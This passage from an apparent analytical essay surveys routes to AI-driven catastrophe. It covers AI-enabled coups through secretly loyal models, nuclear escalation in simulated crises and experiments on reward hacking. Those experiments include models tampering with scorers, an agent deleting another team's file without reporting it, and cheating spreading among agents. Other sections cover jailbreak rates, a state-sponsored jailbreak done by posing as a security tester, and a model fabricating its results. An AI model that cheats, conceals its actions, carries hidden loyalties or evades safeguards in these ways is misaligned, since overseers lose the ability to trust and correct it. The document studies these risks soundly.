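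The RAND team also recognised that an attacker could combine several methods. The survivors of a pandemic might be too few and disorganised to withstand a second attack or a natural disaster. Treating the three threats separately could therefore make extinction look harder to cause than it would be for a determined attacker.

The team concluded that extinction through these three methods isn't plausible unless someone is trying to cause it. That conclusion doesn't cover extinction as a side effect, which Bostrom's machine that computes digits of pi or Critch's automated companies could cause by using the planet for something else. It also doesn't cover methods that a superintelligence might invent and no present-day analyst would think of.

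The RAND study gives some support to the standard story if catastrophe means extinction. An AI that wants everyone dead, deceives people on a large scale and survives without them sounds much more like a hostile superintelligence than like a general or a terrorist using a chatbot. But the study's four requirements don't include a sudden gain in capability. If catastrophe means millions of deaths, the study supports the view that there are several routes, since pandemics and nuclear wars could kill that many people even if nobody was attempting extinction.

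### False alarms and shorter deadlines

Peace between nuclear powers depends partly on each side's belief that it could retaliate after a surprise attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. If both sides have it, neither gains much by attacking first, even in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) discusses how AI could weaken this arrangement without controlling a weapon.

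People may trust machines too much. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer might believe a false alarm from a more impressive system. Such a system would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there is no large record of real ones. An enemy might also hack or deceive it.

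A more accurate warning system can increase the risk that officers believe a false alarm. Suppose the old system gives one false alarm every ten years, and officers mistake 1% of false alarms for real attacks. An AI system reduces false alarms to one per century, but officers trust it so much that they believe 20% of them. The yearly chance that they believe a false alarm doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

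Horowitz expects the danger to change as people gain experience, because they often overrate a new technology at first and may underrate it later. The same kind of system could therefore be dangerous in its early years and later make accidental war less likely. He also says fear of AI accidents could make leaders more cautious from the start. Militaries have only begun to use modern AI around nuclear weapons, so there is almost no evidence about which effect is larger.

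AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that governments are very unlikely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, however readily language models use them in simulated crises. Leaders guard this power closely, and in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep it. The essay's greater concern is that AI could leave leaders less time to think. They have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. Missiles that use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences could reduce this to less than ten minutes.

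Leaders under that kind of pressure tend to settle on the first idea anyone suggests. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later dropped them. They would not have had time to reconsider if they had needed to decide in eight minutes.

### Threatened deterrents and racing states

AI could also help one country find the weapons that another relies on for retaliation. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, any one of which could devastate an attacker. If the attacker has an independent 50% chance of locating each submarine, its chance of locating all ten is about one in a thousand. That rises to about 11% if the chance for each submarine is 80%, and to 60% if it is 95%. The deterrent could therefore seem secure for years and then lose most of its value fairly quickly. The chances would not really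 be independent, since one breakthrough in detection might expose the whole fleet.

Fear of such a breakthrough could be dangerous even if the breakthrough never came. In a World Economic Forum article (2018), RAND researcher Edward Geist warned that new AI capabilities might make people think they will lose if they hesitate. A frightened country might put its weapons on higher alert or automate part of its response. The usual example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. The Global Challenges Foundation's *AI in military decision-making* (2025) warns that AI could also expose command systems to cyberattack, which would give a country another reason to doubt that it could retaliate.

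Horowitz thinks countries with secure arsenals have little reason to take such risks. If so, countries that doubt their ability to retaliate are the most likely to use AI dangerously, and better surveillance by their rivals could make them more likely to do so.

Competition to develop AI could also lead to war. According to AI Frontiers, China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700, roughly a sixth as many, because even a few hundred would make an attack disastrous. But leaders may not feel safe with a sixth of a rival's AI capability, particularly if they expect the rival to pull ahead permanently. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* likewise warns that AI could make the future seem all-or-nothing and might produce weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. A country that expected to lose the race could decide to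 fight while it still had a chance.

Its leaders would only have to believe that the winner will dominate everyone else, and they could be wrong. In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had gained a large lead in bombers and then in missiles. Both leads were imaginary, but belief in them added to the tension that led to the Cuban missile crisis. AI capabilities are harder to count than bombers, so similar mistakes seem quite likely.

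Researchers at RAND have described six ways in which AI could cause the next big war, but they think it probably won't. That seems reasonable for any one mechanism in any one year. Nuclear powers have avoided war with each other through many crises and false alarms, and AI might also help them verify treaties and identify mistakes. But a large nuclear war would kill enough people to count as a catastrophe under any threshold based on deaths alone, so even a small increase in its probability matters. Most of these mechanisms need only AI that militaries already have or could plausibly build soon.

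### Why a coup needs helpers

People who want to seize power have always needed help from others, who can refuse. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared a new government. Civil servants would not carry out its orders, workers held a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days.

A plot that needs many helpers is also hard to hide. If each person who knows about it has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, a plot with 20 members has an 82% chance of staying secret, while one with 500 has less than a 1% chance. Replacing most of the 500 with AI would make secrecy far easier and remove people who might refuse an order.

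Soldiers and officials are not a reliable check on seizures of power. In Chile in 1973 the armed forces carried out the coup, and soldiers in many countries have fired on their fellow citizens. But a leader could never be certain that they would obey, and that uncertainty has probably deterred some coups. Arguments that AI could lead to a coup or to gradual disempowerment both rely on governments no longer needing soldiers and officials, but in a coup someone deliberately takes advantage of this.

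### Three ways to seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, take over a country.

The simplest way to seize power with AI is to build AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the president personally instead of the law. This may not require a fully automated army, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. The AI would have to do the work of soldiers, police and administrators, but it would not have to be smarter than the best of them. The obvious safeguard is to design military AI to refuse illegal orders, though someone then has to decide what it should do when the law is unclear.

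Someone with enough access at an AI company might also train its systems to be secretly loyal to them. The systems would pass their safety tests, go into service in the armed forces or the government, and act on that loyalty only at an opportune moment. If these systems designed later generations of AI, they could pass the loyalty on. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that a person has chosen the goal. Tests of behaviour would be no better at revealing it. Barrett and Baum's fault tree includes a related danger, in which a rogue member of the development team makes the AI's goals unsafe.

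The third possibility is exclusive access. A few officials or executives might control AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons development. They could use it to gain influence gradually until nobody could stop them. This would be easiest after a fast takeoff, and it probably requires AI close to superintelligence. Of the ways people could use AI to seize power, it is therefore the most similar to a sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence, except that the AI does what its controllers want.

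Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies check their systems for hidden loyalties, that several groups have access to the most capable AI, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Whether the last measure works depends on whether a coup would need the systems of every supplier or only one, which is the difference between an AND gate and an OR gate in a fault tree. Suppose an army buys robots from three suppliers, each with an independent 5% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty. If a coup needs the robots of all three, the chance that it is possible is about one in 8,000. If the robots of any one supplier could take the capital while the others stood by, the chance is about 14%, nearly three times what it would be with a single supplier. The army would therefore need other forces that could stop the robots from any one supplier.

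Timing is another weakness in these plots. Until AI replaces soldiers and officials, people can still refuse to install systems designed to follow one person's orders. Rival companies and foreign governments may also have capable AI. A coup is most likely to succeed if AI replaces soldiers and officials faster than legislatures and courts respond, or if an emergency such as a war gives leaders a reason to skip the usual checks.

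Even a successful coup is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Most dictatorships have ended, often because the dictator died or insiders turned against him. AI guards and administrators might never turn against a dictator, and they could keep enforcing his wishes after his death, so his regime could last much longer. To close off most of humanity's future, the regime would also need enough power to dominate the world, or similar regimes would have to take over nearly everywhere.

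### How far each route could go

The routes differ in the kind of harm they could cause and in how capable the AI would have to be.

| Route | Mass death | Lasting tyranny | Extinction | Superintelligence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted biological attack | Yes | Unlikely | Possible, but very difficult | Not for mass death, perhaps for extinction |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Possible if essential services stay down | Unlikely | Very unlikely | No |
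| Deliberate overheating of the planet | Yes | Unlikely | Possible in principle | Unclear |
| Nuclear war that AI helps to cause | Yes | Possible afterwards | Unlikely | No |
| Coup with openly loyal AI | Possible | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Coup through hidden loyalties | Possible | Yes | Unlikely | Probably not |
| Coup through exclusive access | Possible | Yes, perhaps worldwide | Unlikely while people control the AI | Something close to it |

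One route could also lead to another. A war could give a leader an excuse to put AI in charge of the police, and a country might start a war because it feared a rival government was about to gain overwhelming power.

A human takeover could turn into an AI takeover. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, a commenter argued that someone who attempts such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotters would have to trust the AI with weapons and secrets, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. They would get some evidence that the AI was obedient if it handed them power afterwards, but by then they would already have removed the soldiers and officials who might have stopped it from keeping power.

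## Experiments on misaligned behaviour, weapons assistance and simulated crises

Trusting an AI with weapons and secrets is risky because it might break the rules when it could get away with it. Researchers can test for this on a small scale by giving an AI system a task and an easy way to cheat.

### Systems that cheat

An AI system is reward hacking if it gets credit for a task without doing the task properly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for harmful behaviour, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes reward-hacking rates for 20 models. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, five times each (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage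 shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
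| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With roughly 125 runs per model, a rate of 0.8% is about one run. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking of the best models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between 1% and 60%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

Deleting a colleague's file is much less serious than taking over the world, but the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. This view has some support. Faisal reports that in Anthropic research from August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

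A more innocent explanation is that the models don't realise a shortcut is forbidden. Kouremetis (2026) tested this in *Every Model Cheats* by giving 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Misunderstanding therefore seems to explain much of the cheating but not all, because eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions and stronger warnings made four models cheat more.

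The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found the same problem. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When users challenged them afterwards, the models called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time, CyberScoop reports. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspected that the way companies train the models caused the cheating.

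After several incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems during security tests, AISI ran a new OpenAI model through simulated versions of such tests, with its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, including by tampering with software that other people rely on. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has one of the lowest cheating rates Gray Swan has measured. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the two tests may measure different things, in which case a good score on one is weak evidence about the other. All such results are harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested, because they may behave differently when they think nobody is checking.

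These experiments measure what a system tends to do when it has the chance. Any takeover by misaligned AI requires a tendency to behave badly, whether the takeover lasts a week or thirty years. A high cheating rate therefore makes both sudden and slow takeovers more believable, and gives no reason to think the sudden one is more likely. Researchers would have to measure how fast capabilities grow to learn how sudden a takeover might be.

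In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", a weak AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Today's systems often misbehave while they are still weak, and researchers catch them. This gives developers a warning that Bostrom's scenario doesn't include, although a later system might still learn to wait.

### Help with biological weapons

The risk of misuse depends more on how much an AI helps its user than on the AI's own goals. Language models outperform experts on some written biology tests, but these don't measure whether someone can do the practical work. Earlier hands-on trials, including one that Anthropic published in 2025, were very small, short or both.

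Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that simulated part of the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

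Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone who enrolled. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

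This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but few people in either group did. With so few finishers, a trial like this would find no significant effect about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds of success, and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect, assuming the usual 5% rate of false positives. Someone who had considered the two possibilities equally likely should now think there is about a 40% chance that AI doubles the odds.

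Even a modest effect could matter. Suppose that, without help from AI, there is a 1% chance this decade that some group carries out a biological attack that kills millions. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, the chance would rise to 1.4%. If it made success 2.6 times as likely, the top of the estimated range, the chance would rise to 2.6%.

The trial may underestimate the help that AI gives today, because the models it tested are more than a year old and people have since had more practice using AI. It also excluded trained biologists, who are better at recognising a wrong answer. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The trial tested only novices, so it has little bearing on the extinction-level pathogens that RAND's researchers could not rule out.

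AI developers also try to stop their models from giving such help. Gray Swan tests these safeguards by trying to trick models into assisting with biological weapons. A single attempt worked 2.9% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon. Someone who made 50 attempts on Astra would have a 77% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, but real attempts aren't, and a company can close the account of a customer who keeps asking. A successful attempt means only that the model answered when it should have refused. In the trial, people who could ask freely still mostly failed.

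### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a tournament (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six crises against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and were allowed to lie. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

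Each model commanded 14 sides in total, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Gemini chose its all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2's two all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, though in each case the model had already chosen a drastic nuclear option. No model ever surrendered or made even a small concession. After one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

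GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often when a simulated crisis had a deadline. Without one, it used them on one of the six sides it played and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious. Real nuclear crises have deadlines, and AI-guided missiles could shorten them.

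Claude didn't start an all-out nuclear war in any of the 14 simulated crises, but the sample is too small to prove that it never would. A model that started one in a fifth of crises would still have about a 4% chance of starting none in 14.

Earlier experiments had similar results. In Payne's summary, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simpler simulated conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive. That comparison is useful because Payne's tournament had no human players, and people might also have been reckless in a game with a winner, a loser and no real casualties.

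The instructions may have encouraged recklessness too, since Payne gave the leaders personalities and made one of them tolerant of risk. But the largest difference between the simulation and a real war is that a real language model would probably only advise the people who decide whether to launch. The experiments don't measure whether those people would follow its advice. If they came to trust such a system, its reluctance to back down would be dangerous even if it were not superintelligent and had no goals of its own.

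### When AI agents work together

The production web and several other scenarios of gradual catastrophe depend on how AI systems interact. A system that behaves well alone might behave badly in a group.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see one another's submissions. When they knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

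The cheating also carried over to new problems. On a problem with no earlier submissions to look at, 70% of agents that had previously seen cheating succeed cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These were small tasks with automatic checks, and nobody's safety depended on them. But the results weaken a common assumption in plans for controlling AI, that systems fail independently. Suppose a company has ten AI agents check one another's work, and each has a 2% chance of cheating. If their failures are independent, all ten will almost never cheat at once. But if one agent's cheating makes the next much more likely to cheat, ten checkers may be little better than one. This matters for Christiano's scenario, in which many automated systems fail together.

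Other experiments concern harm that no single agent would cause alone. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs each of them $10 to supply. Competition should push the price towards $10, but if each shop expects the other to match any cut, both may keep charging $15 without discussing it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets of this kind. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, partly to avoid a price war. Small, innocent-looking changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on prices. A company could therefore overcharge its customers without meaning to, and a regulator who read the instructions might see nothing wrong.

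The August 2026 version of the paper extends the result to auctions. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that in a market where companies choose how much of each product to sell, the agents divided the products among themselves. Economists had already seen collusion in simpler pricing programs. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that those programs were hard to use in practice, because they often needed long training and competitors could exploit them. Language models can set prices without special training.

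In these markets, the AI serves its owners well and harms everyone else through high prices, which are not a catastrophe. This fits a future in which wealth concentrates in a few hands better than it fits Critch's story, in which the automated companies stop serving even their shareholders.

In another set of experiments, the agents fail to serve even their own interests. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) simulates agents that share a lake, a pasture or the environment's capacity to absorb pollution. In the lake version, the agents catch fish every month and then discuss what to do next. If they catch too many, the fish die out.

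Even slightly greedy agents can exhaust the lake. Suppose it starts with 100 tons of fish, the most it can hold, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can each take 10 tons a month forever. If each takes 12 tons instead, the lake has 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, which is less than the 60 they plan to catch.

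According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, and most failures came from not thinking through the long-term consequences. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which reran the simulation with five copies of the same model at a time, considers the same explanation. In a related experiment, agents that explicitly considered the future managed the resource better.

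If short-sightedness is the cause, better models may solve the problem, and many of the tests used models that are now old. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, used GPT-4.1 and others of that generation. But better models might make collusion worse, because an agent that predicts its rivals more accurately should find it easier to keep prices high.

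The lake simulation also lacks the conflict at the centre of Critch's story. All the agents need the fish, so a good enough plan helps them all. But Critch's companies don't need the resources they use up.

### Why the slow routes have few experiments

The biological trial is the most direct test of its route to catastrophe, because it compared people with and without AI and had both groups do the physical work. It also had the least alarming result. The nuclear simulations ended in disaster far more often, but they are much less like the decision a real government would face. Research on cheating has the most data but is the furthest from the catastrophe it concerns, since tests of file storage or software cannot show whether an AI would seize a country.

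Gradual disempowerment is harder to test than misaligned behaviour, weapons assistance or decisions in a simulated crisis. An experimenter would need a country where AI does most of the work, a similar country where it doesn't, and several decades. A smaller laboratory study would leave out the most important part, the loss of bargaining power, because participants would keep their jobs, savings and votes outside it. The accumulative hypothesis has the further problem that the harm comes from many failures at once. Researchers can measure one harm at a time, but not how a whole society responds when several get steadily worse for fifteen years.

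The lack of experiments on the slow routes isn't evidence that those routes are implausible. Nobody could have run such experiments, so they would be missing whether the routes were real or not. The biological trial, by contrast, had some chance of finding a large effect, so finding none was slightly informative. Nobody can safely release a hostile superintelligence to see what it does either, so if missing experiments counted against gradual disempowerment, they would also count against a sudden takeover.

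Researchers could still test parts of the slow routes. One claim in the argument for gradual disempowerment is that people who rely on AI lose the skills they would need to take back decisions from it. A company could give half its managers an AI adviser for two years, slip in some bad advice to see who overrules it, and then remove the adviser to see who can still do the job. If the managers caught the bad advice and worked as well without the adviser as they had before the experiment, that claim would look much weaker.

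## What incidents and use of deployed AI show

Some problems with deployed AI already resemble early steps on the routes to catastrophe. These problems arose under real conditions, unlike most of the experimental results. But we can't observe the same war or job market without AI, so it is often hard to tell how much difference the AI made.

### Hacking

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a cybersecurity company testing defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. The targets were about 30 organisations, including large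 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The hackers got into only a small number of them. Anthropic also found that Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

If people have to do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many campaigns. The real gain was probably smaller, because the remaining work included the hardest decisions. A catastrophic cyberattack would also have to cut off something like electricity or water across a large region for weeks, which is far more than stealing data from a few organisations. Still, the case is good evidence that misuse doesn't require superintelligence, and that an AI with no hostile goals may help people who deceive it.

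AI has since become better at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and first gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software.

Epoch AI weighed the public evidence in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write code that uses it to take control. Epoch AI found a real jump in Mythos' ability to write such code, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was less clear whether Mythos was much more useful in practice for finding flaws. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch caused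 no disaster. This is some evidence that the benchmarks overstate the danger, but attackers may need months to learn what a new tool can do.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. But the simulated networks had no active defenders. The technology journalist Quinn reported that the institute therefore could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. This uncertainty matters for assessing the risk of catastrophe, because an attack on a country's power supply would have to defeat people trying to restore it.

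### The Maven system and the Minab school

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted messages into one picture of a battlefield. It also suggests which unit should strike a target and with what weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and the United States used Maven from the first day. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

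On the first day, American missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children.

Press accounts disagree about how far AI was responsible for the school strike in Iran. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including relying too much on Palantir's technology. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and outdated data. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

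Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The Pentagon's findings might settle the matter. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

These accounts could all be partly right. An old record may have been wrong before Maven used it, and people may have had too little time to notice. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that reviewers get an "exceedingly small" amount of time to check each target. If analysts working without AI approve 100 targets a day and get 0.5% of them wrong, they make one mistake every two days. If they approve 1,000 a day with AI and get only 0.2% wrong, they are more accurate but make two mistakes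 a day.

In Iran, faster bombing has not brought the earlier end to the war that could have offset more mistakes per day. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the fighting was still going on in November.

It is also hard to say whether Maven made such tragedies more likely. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021, neither of which involved AI targeting on this scale. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early use of the system in Somalia and found more civilian harm after its introduction and no evidence that it had reduced harm. More AI might have helped in Minab, since software can compare old and new satellite images or check a target against an online map. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American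 government on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that militaries don't get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

Ten million deaths, one threshold for a global catastrophe, is about 64,000 times the toll at Minab. The events also differ in kind. For AI to contribute to a nuclear war, it would have to help bring two nuclear powers into conflict, and more frequent strikes on schools would not do that by themselves.

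### A false report about a Chinese ship

An incident in spring 2026 came closer to that. An analyst at an American special operations command used AI to work out what a Chinese ship near the Middle East was carrying, and wrongly reported that it held parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN journalists revealed the incident in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026), the military sent up planes and prepared to board the ship before anyone established that the report was false.

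One of CNN's sources said the mistake "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors eventually searched it and found none, and no war followed. For the 2026 mistake to start a war, American forces would have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to keep escalating.

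Even so, this is the kind of accident Horowitz worries about, in which people trust an impressive system too readily. It involved two nuclear powers and an ordinary analyst, and it didn't require the AI to have its own goals or control a weapon. The *Yinhe* case also suggests that governments can make such mistakes without AI, so the danger depends on whether AI makes them more common or leaves less time to correct them.

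### Handing over judgement to a chatbot

The theory of gradual disempowerment is about whole societies, but part of the process could begin with individuals who let AI decide things for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic when the paper appeared, and the other two had co-written the paper by Kulveit and colleagues that set out the theory.

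The researchers counted a person as disempowered to the extent that the person believed false things, made value judgements that were not really their own, or acted against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so they mainly measured whether a conversation could have these effects. They used one Claude model to discard irrelevant conversations and another to rate this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

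The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion that government agents were following them. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they had done something they came to regret, such as sending a romantic message Claude had written. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

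At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 severe cases daily. But a rate this low is sensitive to mistakes by the model that rates the conversations. If it wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the cases counted as severe. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases. The rate could also be too low, because people who acted on bad advice may never have returned to mention it.

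Two other results in the study bear more directly on the theory. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not explain why. Users may have changed, or different users may have started leaving ratings. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a risk of disempowerment, which is some evidence for Davidson's suggestion that customers might prefer AI that flatters them. But they gave lower ratings when they already regretted what they had done, so at least some of them notice the problem afterwards.

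None of this measures political or economic power. Someone who lets Claude write every message to an ex-partner can still vote and usually still has a job. The study is stronger evidence that people will willingly hand decisions to AI than that they will be unable to take them back.

### Young workers

If AI made workers unnecessary, the first signs might appear among people looking for their first job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence that AI was displacing workers across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

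The 19% gap is relative to less exposed jobs, so employment in the exposed jobs did not necessarily fall by 19%. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 25%, employment in the exposed ones would have grown by about 1%. The gap could have causes other than AI. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and programming is one of the most exposed occupations. A steadily widening gap is harder to explain this way, because a one-time correction should eventually end.

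Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that total employment had not discernibly fallen. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible. But SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

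Even a large effect on young workers would not by itself confirm the theory of gradual disempowerment. Tractors eliminated most farm jobs, and farm workers' children found other work and kept their political influence. Other findings would do more to separate the theory from ordinary technological change:

| Subject | Would support the theory | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
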